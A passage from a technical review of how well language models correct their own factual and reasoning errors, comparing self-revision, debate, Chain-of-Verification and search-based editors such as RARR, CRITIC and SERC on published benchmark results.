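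That trade is favourable for Gemma because so many of its claims are false, but it would be much less so for a more accurate model. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 claims are false and the probes perform as they did on Gemma, catching 56% of false claims and wrongly flagging about 1.8% of the others. They would catch 11 false claims, of which the model would correct two or three and retract four. They would also flag about 18 true claims, nearly all of which the model would change or withdraw. The interruptions might still prevent later errors. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more false claims through.

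## Revising a finished answer without outside help

A critic that reviews a finished answer can read all of it at once and doesn't delay each sentence. The easiest critic to use is the model that wrote the answer. Any chatbot user can try this by replying "check that and fix any mistakes". Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether the second version is usually better than the first.

### Generate, critique, rewrite

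Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known form of this procedure. A model $M$ writes a first answer $y_0$ to a request $x$. A second prompt, $p_{fb}$, asks the same model for specific criticism $f_t$ of its latest answer. A third, $p_{ref}$, asks it to rewrite the answer using that criticism and the earlier attempts:

$$f_t = M(p_{fb}, x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{ref}, x, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t).$$

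The loop ends when the model finds nothing more to improve or reaches a set number of rounds.

Madaan and colleagues reported that having models revise their own answers raised scores by an average of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. Several tasks were scored on qualities such as how engaging a reply was, which a second draft can nearly always improve. The gain was close to zero on school mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Scores rose from 44.0 to 67.0 on CommonGen-Hard, which requires a text that uses every word on a long list. A model can find a missing word by comparing its text with the list.

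A model revising a biography without outside help has nothing to check the text against. If it reviews its draft about Odile Verstraken, it may well flag that the draft mentions a national prize without naming it. The rewrite would then name the prize, adding another false claim, since she never won one.

### The puzzle of the second answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct answer in the first place. They prompted the model for an answer, then for a review of it, then for a new answer, and ran up to two rounds of correction. They then repeated the experiment but used the correct answers, called oracle labels, to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. The table shows the percentage of right answers. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday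 knowledge, and HotpotQA consists of questions that require combining several facts, which the model had to recall from memory in this study.

| | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
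| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

The labels account for the whole difference between the success earlier papers reported and the failure here. Without them, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell so far that the model must have changed at least half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the wrong options on that test often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them.

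GPT-4's well-known drop from 95.5% to 91.5% is weaker evidence than it appears, because it may be due to chance. By Reitich's bounds, given earlier, the net loss of eight answers could mean anything from 8 spoiled and none repaired to 17 spoiled and 9 repaired. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.008 for the first split and 0.17 for the second. The consistency of the results is stronger evidence. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, and Llama-2's drop on GSM8K, from 62.0% to 43.5% in one round, is far too large to be noise.

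The wording of the review prompt affected how much accuracy fell. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to assume that its answer could be right or wrong and to report any serious problems, its GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to 88.0%. When they asked it to verify the answer and explain, the score fell only to 91.0%, a loss of one problem in 200. None of the wordings they tried raised the score on either test, for GPT-4-Turbo or for Llama-2.

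"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" argues that a well-trained model with a good prompt already gives the best response it can. A request for review adds no new information about the problem and may pull the model away from that response. The paper applies the same reasoning to Self-Refine's success on CommonGen-Hard, where the feedback prompt had described the task more fully than the first prompt did. In a rerun with the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8, and Self-Refine's revision lowered the score to 75.1.

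This explains why revision so often fails, but it assumes too much, because a model's first response is not always its best. In the snowballing experiments described earlier, models often rejected their own false justifications when given them separately. A second pass could help in such cases if the model has to do something other than judge the same answer again.

### Debate among copies of one model

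Some researchers hoped that several copies of a model would criticise each other better than one copy criticises itself. In Du and colleagues' debate method, three copies answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The copies share the same training, so a debate adds no outside knowledge.

Du and colleagues had tested the method on 100 GSM8K problems. Huang and colleagues repeated it with GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test problems and compared it with self-consistency, which takes a vote among independent answers. A single GPT-3.5 answer was right 76.7% of the time.

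| Responses generated | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A debate among three copies with two rounds of revision generates nine responses, and a vote among nine independent answers solved about 69 more problems. Debate did slightly better than a vote among three answers, which uses a third as many responses. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is a kind of vote in which the models, rather than a count, select the winner. Debate may do worse because the copies are no longer independent once they have read each other's answers, so a persuasive mistake can spread.

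The comparison covers one old model and one kind of problem. Voting requires short answers that can be matched with one another. Ten biographies of Verstraken will all differ, so simple voting can't replace revision for that task. The result is also weak evidence about debates between different models, which may have different information.

### Checking facts without sight of the draft

Chain-of-Verification is the strongest reply to Huang and colleagues where facts are concerned. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, prompted a single model to go through four steps:

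1. It writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final version that takes account of any conflicts between the draft and the answers.

In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York. The draft lists Hillary Clinton, so the second step produces the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" The model's answer is Chicago, so the final list leaves her out. For the Verstraken biography, one question might be "What was Odile Verstraken's field?"

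The third step works best when the model can't see the draft. If it can see "marine biologist" there, it will probably give the same answer again. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested four versions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, below the draft. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version also gives each question its own prompt, so that the answers can't influence one another. The factor+revise version adds a separate comparison of each answer with the draft before the final rewrite.

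The form of the question matters for the same reason. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the suspect claim, and the researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in such questions whether it was true or not. On one list task, the factored version had a precision of 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions.

#### Why separate questions get better answers

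The experiments used Llama 65B, an early 2023 model that had not been trained to follow instructions. On list questions such as the one about New York, only about 17% of the names in its drafts were right, but it answered about 70% of the verification questions correctly. The two figures measure different things, since listing Clinton counts as an error in the first and giving her correct birthplace counts as a right answer in the second. Still, the gap resolves the puzzle by showing that the model had learned facts that its draft contradicted.

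One likely reason is that biographical texts usually start from a person and give the birthplace, so "Where was Clinton born?" resembles the training data. To list politicians born in a city, the model has to go from the place to the people and keep producing names after the easy ones run out.

The effect on the lists follows from the 70% figure. If the model gets the birthplace wrong for someone who belongs on the list, it will usually remove a true entry. If it gets the birthplace wrong for someone who doesn't belong, it will usually name another city that also doesn't match the list, and so still remove the entry. The lists should therefore lose about 30% of their true names and more than 70% of their false ones. In the two-step version, true names per list fell from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of 36%, and false ones from 2.95 to 0.68, a loss of 77%. Precision rose from 17% to 36% entirely because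 names were removed.

#### True and false facts in the biographies

On biographies, factor+revise raised factual precision from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts per text fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying precision by the number of facts gives the number of true facts per text, and the remainder are false. These counts are approximate because the score averages the precision of each biography, and biographies differ in length.

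| | Precision | Facts | True, about | False, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The best version reduced the number of false facts per biography by about 3.8, half of the total, and the number of true ones by about 0.5. The model could have produced these totals by deleting 3.8 false facts and 0.5 true ones without correcting anything, or by correcting two false facts and deleting 1.8 others along with 2.5 true ones. The paper does not report which happened.

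Explicitly comparing against the draft helped more than hiding it. Hiding the draft, as the factored version does, raised the score 2.9 points over the joint version, and adding the comparison raised it another 7.7. The version with the comparison also kept more true facts than the simpler versions, which lost between 1.5 and 1.8 of them, perhaps because a model that has to compare and rewrite in one step drops claims it has no reason to doubt.

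Shorter texts do not automatically score better on this measure. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut the long biographies of another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences, precision rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%. Chain-of-Verification must therefore have removed false claims at a higher rate than true ones. The researchers also point out that the method took Llama 65B past ChatGPT, which scored 58.7%. But ChatGPT's biographies were much longer and, by the same calculation, contained about 20 true facts, more than twice as many.

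The clearest sign of real correction comes from a smaller experiment on 418 MultiSpanQA questions, each with more than one answer, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. The factored version raised precision from 40% to 50%, and recall, the share of expected answers the model gave, from 38% to 46%. Deleting answers cannot raise recall, so the model must have added right answers that were missing from its drafts.

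The comparison favored the full method in computation, since the method needs a separate call for every question and the draft took a single pass. The study did not test other ways of using the same computation. A current reasoning model may generate similar questions before it answers, in which case its first answer already includes some of the gain.

### Results on newer models

Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023, but newer models can still lose accuracy when they revise their answers repeatedly. Liu and Meng (2026), in *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and on StrategyQA, the yes-or-no test that requires combining facts. With repeated revision, OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. The other four got worse, including GPT-5, which lost 1.8 points.

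The two groups differed in how often a model changed a right answer to a wrong one. The three models that did not lose accuracy had corruption rates of 0.5% or less. This fits the break-even formula given earlier, which shows that an accurate model loses accuracy unless its corruption rate is very low. GPT-4o-mini had a corruption rate of only 2% but lost 6.2 points. A single round at that rate can lower accuracy by at most two points, so the loss must have built up over several rounds.

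Liu and Meng then told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything. The corruption rate fell to zero, and the loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. In a revised version of the paper, *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, they write that prompts can stop a model from spoiling its answers, but raising the correction rate probably takes training. They also tried stopping the loop based on the model's stated confidence. That halted the decline, but asking the model for its confidence lowered its score by 3.8 points.

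Zhang found more mixed results in open models, most of which start from lower accuracy. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, but for only 10 of 28 on school mathematics. On Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a description of correlations, revision lowered accuracy for 9 of 26 models and raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's from 56.1% to 83.7%.

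Zhang also trained a small classifier to decide whether to ask for a revision, based on the first answer and signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder on Corr2Cause, the classifier blocked every useful revision, and accuracy stayed at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because it cannot be confirmed from the surviving records, for every model, that the test questions were not used to tune the classifier.

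*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, the paper that sorted methods into intrinsic, external and fine-tuned, reaches a more favorable conclusion. It tested several methods on its benchmark, CorrectBench, using about 100 questions from each of seven tests. The paper reports these average scores over several models. Chain-of-thought here means an instruction to reason step by step, with no revision.

| | First answer | Chain-of-thought | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
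|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8 | 83.3 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 78.5 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 18.6 | 16.5 | 40.7 | 37.4 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| MATH | 75.1 | 72.6 | 81.8 | 79.3 |

Asking the model to reason step by step worked as well as either form of revision on school mathematics but not on MATH, so the gain from revision on MATH may be real. Other methods that used no outside help did much worse. A version of Reflexion without tools lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of the six tests where it was tried. DeepSeek-V3, which the paper classifies as a reasoning model, stayed close to its baseline on most tests.

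The 22-point gain on GPQA is the most striking figure and the least believable, because the first answers scored only 18.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Something other than a lack of knowledge must have lowered the first score.

### Gains that come from the answer format

A second pass can raise a model's measured accuracy even when its conclusion stays the same. Most tests use a program that looks for the final answer in a particular form, such as a letter in brackets. If a model reaches the correct option, C, but doesn't write it in that form, the program marks the answer wrong. If the revised answer ends in "(C)", the program marks it right, and the experiment counts the change as a corrected error.

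*The Calibration Floor* (2026) measured how much of the effect arises this way. It divided each change in accuracy into a content part, from questions where the program could read both answers, and a format part, from questions where it could read only one. In the 12 experiments with a meaningful share of unreadable answers, the format part was larger. In all five experiments with very large models, the content part was exactly zero, although total accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points. The tests of large models had less statistical power than the rest, but with a content part of zero, the gains are hard to attribute to anything other than format.

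The paper does not examine CorrectBench or Zhang's records, but its result is a good reason to doubt the GPQA gain and Llama-3.1-8B's large gain on school mathematics in Zhang's study. Experimenters could settle the question by reporting how many answers the program failed to read.

The paper also describes how a model's capability limits intrinsic self-correction. Small models make many errors but judge their answers too poorly to fix them, while capable models judge better but have few errors left to fix. Only one of the paper's experiments fell between these two cases, and its gain on questions held back for a final test was negligible.

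### Checkable puzzles and exam questions

Stav and colleagues asked which tasks benefit from revision. They had five models answer questions from several tests, then revise each answer once without outside help. Results differed most between satisfiability (SAT) puzzles (the true-or-false assignments described earlier) and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The table shows correction and corruption rates calculated from their counts. The Gemini Pro row uses Gemini 3 Pro for the puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam.

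| | Puzzles, right before and after | Puzzles, corrected / spoiled | Exam, right before and after | Exam, corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% / 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% / 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% / 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% / 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% / 52% |
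| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 100% / 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% / 27% |

When the models revised their answers to the puzzles, they corrected at least half of the wrong ones and almost never made a right one wrong, because they could check each condition in turn and see which had failed.

The exam gains were smaller, and four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Those four gained only because they had so few right answers to lose. On questions with five options, a program that started at DeepSeek's 13.5% and always switched to another option at random would reach 21.6%, slightly better than DeepSeek's 20.0%. Stav and colleagues mark DeepSeek's gain as statistically significant, but by the two-sided McNemar test used earlier, a split as uneven as its 30 answers corrected and 17 spoiled would occur by chance about 8% of the time. These figures give little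 sign that the models could tell which of their answers were wrong.

Even the puzzle results do not resolve one of Huang and colleagues' objections. The first prompt was to find an assignment that satisfies every condition, while the revision prompt added a procedure for checking the conditions one by one. Including that procedure in the first prompt might have produced part of the gain. The study did not test this or compare revision with several independent attempts.

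Self-correction can also fail on puzzles whose answers are easy to check. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) tested Self-Refine on sorting words alphabetically and on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. From one attempt to the next, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 10 points to 88.8% on sorting but fell by 4 points to 29.6% on the Game of 24. In the Game of 24, this corresponds to 10 wrong answers corrected and 14 correct answers made wrong, out of 98, so the fall could easily be chance. But a reliable checker would be unlikely to spoil 14 correct answers that it could test with three arithmetic steps. An easy check helps only if the model carries it out and keeps the answers that pass.

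### Writing an answer and choosing one

The effect of revision also depends on the form of the answer. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, letting them revise up to five times. One set of questions asked what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other was a subset of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

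On open-ended questions, most of the improvement came in the first two rounds of revision. On TruthfulQA, many of the early changes replaced a misconception with the truth. In later rounds, the models increasingly changed right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy levelled off or fell. On multiple-choice questions, the models seldom changed their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. The overall pattern was the same with larger models and with step-by-step prompts.

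This seems to contradict the finding by Huang and colleagues that GPT-3.5 changed half of its right answers on a multiple-choice test. The two experiments used different models and different prompts. Rahmani and colleagues asked only for a review of previous responses and a final answer, whereas Huang and colleagues had the model criticize its answer in a separate step before answering again. A model is probably more likely to change its answer when it has just written a list of objections.

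TruthfulQA is the closest of these tests to ordinary hallucination, and its early gains are encouraging, but they concern an unusual kind of error. Training data often contains a widespread misconception next to its refutation, so a model that first repeats the misconception may produce the correction when it revises its answer. Revision is less likely to fix a false claim that few texts refute, such as the claim that Verstraken studied coral.

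### What predicts a gain

The best evidence on task properties comes from 23 reasoning tasks in the study by Stav and colleagues. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated each task on how easily an answer could be verified and how much reasoning it required. Both ratings predicted the average gain from revision, with rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 would be a perfect match. Accuracy before revision barely predicted the gain, so low starting accuracy does not explain these correlations.

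| Task | Ease of verification (1–100) | Reasoning required (1–100) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (who lives in which house) | 36 | 97 | +16.2 |
| Arithmetic with times and dates | 66 | 60 | +12.7 |
| Counting objects | 70 | 34 | +10.1 |
| Questions about sport | 17 | 33 | −2.5 |
| Recognising sarcasm | 18 | 22 | −3.4 |
| Recommending films | 8 | 12 | −4.3 |

The correlations are weaker for single models, and the ratings are the opinions of two language models, although the two agreed closely. The pattern is still plausible, because a second pass can redo the reasoning, and the model can better judge whether to keep the result when it is easy to check. Tasks that scored low on both reasoning and ease of checking showed small gains at best and often losses. The sports questions, which depend most on knowledge, were among those with losses.

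Self-correction is also more likely to help when an answer can be divided into parts. Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing cases of success with feedback from a prompted model on general tasks, except on tasks where the model can break down its response and check each piece. Chain-of-Verification depends on this. A biography or a list can be separated into claims, and the model may answer a short question about each claim more accurately than it wrote the original text.

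For revision to help, the first attempt must also have left some of the model's reasoning or knowledge unused. Llama 65B wrote its lists without reasoning first, and asking it separate questions brought out knowledge it had not used. Liu and Meng's results suggest that newer models may leave little for revision to recover, at least in mathematics and short questions.

Recalled facts have only some of these properties. The claims in a long text are easy to separate, and a model writing a long list may well make errors it would avoid if asked about each item separately. But there is usually no calculation to redo and no condition to test, so the model checks one recalled answer against another. A separate question about Verstraken's field may recover "botanist" if the model ever learned it. Otherwise the question will produce another guess, which can cast doubt on the draft but not correct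 it.

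## Revising a finished answer with outside evidence

Methods that use outside evidence add a search engine or another tool to the cycle of checking and rewriting. They can supply facts the model never learned, such as Odile Verstraken's field, provided they find the right evidence, interpret it correctly and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

### From a false sentence to a corrected one

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, set out a procedure that many later systems still follow. One of the worked examples in its prompts is a short text about the nose. The text explains that breathing switches between the nostrils, and adds: "When you sleep, you switch about every 45 minutes." The system handles this sentence in four steps:

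1. A language model reads the text and writes questions that cover its claims, including how often the nostrils switch. Many later systems first split the text into separate claims and write a query for each.
2. The system searches Google for each question, cuts the top five pages into passages of four sentences and keeps the most relevant passage. Here it finds an article about a small study from 2016, which put the interval at about two hours.
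3. The model states the answer that the text implies (45 minutes) and the answer that the passage implies (2 hours), then decides whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, the model identifies the words at fault and rewrites the text, changing as little as possible. The sentence now gives the interval as 2 hours.

The system repeats the last two steps for every question and attaches up to five passages as evidence. It rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or half of the text.

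Gao and colleagues score the result on attribution, the share of sentences that the attached evidence fully supports, and on preservation. For an original text $x$ and a revision $y$, preservation is

$$\max\left(1-\frac{\text{Lev}(x,y)}{\text{length}(x)},\,0\right),$$

where $\text{Lev}$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. Replacing "45 minutes" with "2 hours" takes 7 changes in a sentence of 50 characters, so preservation is 86%. It drops to zero if human raters find that the revision no longer serves the text's original purpose.

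On answers to factual questions by Google's PaLM model, RARR raised attribution from 35.4% to 43.4% and kept the purpose of 90% of the texts. An older editor called EFEC reached 48.3% but kept the purpose of only 16%, because it often cut a text to one sentence. One text about an Indian pay commission gave the wrong year for the commission's report. RARR corrected the year from 2016 to 2015, while EFEC deleted the mention of the report and the name of the commission's head.

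An attributed claim can still be false, since its source may be wrong. But when Gao and colleagues had PaLM extract a short answer from each text, the answers from the revised texts were right roughly 5% more often. On yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, revision slightly lowered accuracy.

### What the search engine contributes

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) tested the same kind of revision with and without tools. Their system has a model answer a question step by step, criticise the answer with the help of Google, and revise it up to three times. In the version without tools, the prompts are the same but the model has to make up the "search results" from memory. The table shows the percentage of questions ChatGPT answered exactly right, out of 500 in each set.

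| | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, from memory | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Vote among ten answers | 52.6 | 75.4 | 35.8 |
| Revised without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Revised with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| Searching while answering (ReAct) | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
| ReAct, then revised with search | 60.4 | 75.5 | 37.9 |

Revision without search raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points, less than voting did. Revision with search raised it by 6.7 points, so most of the benefit came from the evidence. On TriviaQA, however, voting worked just as well as revision with search.

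### Verdicts from running code

A search result rarely settles a claim, because someone still has to judge whether the page is reliable, whether it concerns the right person and whether it conflicts with the text. A software test involves far less judgement. If a program should add 95 minutes to 14:40 and returns 16:05 instead of 16:15, the program is wrong, unless the test itself contains a mistake. Passing a test proves less than failing one, because the program may still fail on inputs that nobody tested.

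This advantage depends on having tests. In CRITIC's mathematics experiments, the model wrote programs and an interpreter ran them, but the interpreter reported only error messages and results, so it could not flag a program that ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing. ChatGPT's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with this feedback and to 77.0% without it. For an older model, text-davinci-003, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 72.2% with the interpreter and fell to 68.3% without it.

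### Newer ways of weighing evidence

RARR compares the text with one passage at a time, although passages can contradict each other and one passage can be relevant to several claims. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, consider the passages together. Their system splits an answer into claims, retrieves passages for each, and has a model judge which passages support or contradict which claims. It then calculates the probability that each claim is true. Every claim starts at 50%, and a passage from a reliable source starts at 99%. Supporting passages raise a claim's probability and contradicting ones lower it.

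The system treats claims that end below 50% as false, and the model rewrites them using all the passages connected to them. A claim with no relevant passage stays at 50%, and the system prompts the model to leave it out. The system keeps the new version only if its own measure of factual precision has risen.

*SERC* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from error-correcting codes, which detect damaged data with a small number of well-chosen checks. It writes one query per sentence instead of one per claim. It keeps the claims that the evidence supports, replaces those that the evidence contradicts and deletes those that the evidence does not mention. The model then writes each sentence from the corrected claims without seeing the old sentence, so it cannot copy the error back.

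Before any of this, SERC compares the subject of the draft with the subject of the search results. If they differ, it discards the draft and writes a new one from the search results. When the researchers switched this check off, SERC revised a draft that wrongly described an ornithologist as a footballer, and the revised version called him "a Brazilian ornithologist and former attacking midfielder".

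Kim and colleagues report both precision and the number of claims per biography, so we can estimate how many claims were true and how many were false. The table omits Re-Ex, another baseline.

| | Llama-3-8B, precision | True / false claims | Qwen2.5-14B, precision | True / false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 59.8% | 14.3 / 9.6 | 48.5% | 10.3 / 10.9 |
| Chain-of-Verification, no search | 55.5% | 9.6 / 7.7 | 46.3% | 6.9 / 8.0 |
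| Chain-of-Verification with search | 72.7% | 12.9 / 4.8 | 74.3% | 13.0 / 4.5 |
| RARR | 80.0% | 18.4 / 4.6 | 76.5% | 16.2 / 5.0 |
| SERC | 85.7% | 15.9 / 2.7 | 81.5% | 18.4 / 4.2 |

With Qwen, SERC removed almost seven false claims per biography and added eight true ones, so it must have replaced false claims or brought in new facts from its searches. With Llama, SERC had the best precision, but RARR's biographies contained 2.5 more true claims and only two more false ones, so a reader who wants a full account might reasonably prefer RARR.

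SERC used about 39,500 tokens per biography, compared with 29,700 for RARR. Checking every claim separately used 72,600 and gave worse results for Llama in a test on 20 biographies. In the same test, SERC without search lowered Llama's precision from 68.3% to 67.0% and cut the number of claims from 25 to 17.

### Retrieving before or after the first answer

Most of these results compare a revised answer, written with search results, with a first answer written from memory. The difference combines the value of the evidence with the value of correcting. Let $p_{mem}$ be accuracy from memory, $p_{ret}$ the accuracy of a first answer written with the search results already in view, and $p_{corr}$ accuracy after evidence-based revision. Then

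$$p_{corr}-p_{mem}=(p_{ret}-p_{mem})+(p_{corr}-p_{ret}).$$

Correction adds only the difference between a model's score after revision and its score when it reads the same evidence before answering. If a model scores 60% from memory, 80% after revision and 80% when it reads the same pages first, correction has added nothing. Kamoi and colleagues criticised RARR for leaving out this comparison, and SERC's experiments also omit it.

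CRITIC comes closer because it compares revision with ReAct, which searches while working out its first answer. Revising an answer written from memory beat ReAct on all three sets of questions. This is only limited support for correction, because ReAct scored nine points below memory alone on TriviaQA, so it was using the search engine badly. Revising ReAct's answers raised accuracy by 8.4 points on AmbigNQ and 11.8 on TriviaQA, though most of the TriviaQA gain only recovered what the first search had lost. On HotpotQA it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, or six questions in 500, which could easily be chance.

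Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared FactCorrector with a simpler method in which the model uses only passages retrieved for the user's question and doesn't check separate claims. They ran the comparison on VELI5, a benchmark they built from 17,522 questions on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Half of the answers are the forum's most popular replies, and a language model wrote the other half with deliberate errors. The table gives factual precision for 200 of these answers.

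| | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B | Granite 4.0 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 78% | 70% | 74% | 62% |
| Rewritten from memory | 95% | 91% | 94% | 72% |
| Rewritten from passages on the question | 96% | 91% | 86% | 79% |
| FactCorrector | 97% | 93% | 93% | 84% |

FactCorrector gained an average of 21 points, while rewriting from memory and rewriting with passages on the question each gained 17. The researchers suspect that the models had seen similar Reddit discussions in training, which would explain why rewriting from memory worked so well. On biographies, rewriting from memory barely helped on average, but FactCorrector and the passages on the question both helped a great deal, by almost the same average amount. The gains on biographies therefore came from the evidence, with no measurable benefit from checking claim by claim.

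Even the four-point lead on VELI5 is uncertain. Each model corrected the answers and also judged them, using the critic that FactCorrector is built on. The same 200 original answers scored between 62% and 78% depending on which model judged them, a 16-point range.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) provides the most direct comparison, using a system for engineering documents. The system retrieves documents before answering, checks each claim in the answer against them, and searches again when its confidence is low. Joseph reports a FActScore of 55.9 for self-verification alone, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for the combination. The advertised 28% improvement is over self-verification alone, and the improvement over retrieval alone is 17%.

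All three figures match, in order, the scores that Dhuliawala and colleagues published in 2023 for Llama 65B's unrevised biographies, the joint version of Chain-of-Verification and its best version. Three exact matches between different models, methods and subjects are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The results would otherwise be good evidence for correction, but they should not count unless someone can explain the overlap.

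Correction can be useful even where it works no better than retrieving evidence before answering. An editor may need to check a text that another person or model has already written. A draft can also supply more specific search queries than the original question, an idea FLARE uses when it searches during generation.

### Wrong, missing and misread evidence

RARR changed a correct statement that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC because it found a page promoting the show on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns. The page was accurate, but the model wrongly treated it as evidence about the original broadcast.

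The wording of a query can also favour the original error. One text claimed that California produces the most peaches. A search for the whole sentence found an article that supported the claim, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. Chain-of-Verification works better with open questions for the same reason.

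Correcting one claim may leave a conclusion that no longer follows. One model-generated answer was that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR correctly changed five fingers to four but kept the conclusion.

Claims that combine several facts need several pieces of evidence, and a search may find only some of them. *CECOR* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to correct such claims and used GPT-4o-mini to rate the corrected claims from 0 to 1. When the top three search results replaced hand-picked evidence, one model's ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.45 on one test and from 0.74 to 0.48 on another. The same model's rating did not fall on claims that involve a single fact.

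Zhu and colleagues also show that some measures of correction can be misleading. On one test, a program that returned every false claim unchanged scored 63 on a standard measure of word overlap, while GPT-4o-mini scored at most 59. The unchanged claims shared most of their words with the right answers.

When a search finds no evidence about a claim, RARR tends to keep the claim even though it may be false, while SERC and FactCorrector remove it at the risk of losing a true statement. For example, if a biography correctly says that a woman named Verstraken was born in Ghent, but no website mentions her birthplace, RARR would leave the birthplace in and the other two would take it out.

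Attaching sources to a revised text can also mislead readers, who may assume that a list of real, relevant pages supports the whole text. After RARR's revisions, raters judged that the attached passages fully supported only 43% of sentences in answers to factual questions and 28% in conversational replies. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend marking the parts that the evidence does not support.

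### Damage to true claims

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had people examine 30 corrected answers from VELI5 to see what precision does not measure. FactCorrector had corrected 67.4% of the false claims but preserved only 60.9% of the true ones. It lost 27.7% of the true claims, and the rest were partly preserved or impossible to classify. The average answer had 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones, so the system corrected about 1.6 false claims and lost about 1.2 true ones per answer. The sample is small, but these results are much less favourable than the precision scores.

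A second experiment used 100 true claims, each with some passages that supported it and others that contradicted it. FactCorrector should have left every claim unchanged, but according to an AI judge, it altered the meaning of 13% of them with Mixtral, 22% with Granite and 40% with Llama.

Requiring clear disagreement between the text and the evidence before any edit gives some protection against wrong changes. RARR left 90% of texts unchanged when the evidence already supported nearly everything in them. With this check switched off, it changed a statement that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. It replaced the currents with ships' ballast water because the search had found a general page about how ballast water spreads invasive species.

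### When good feedback fails

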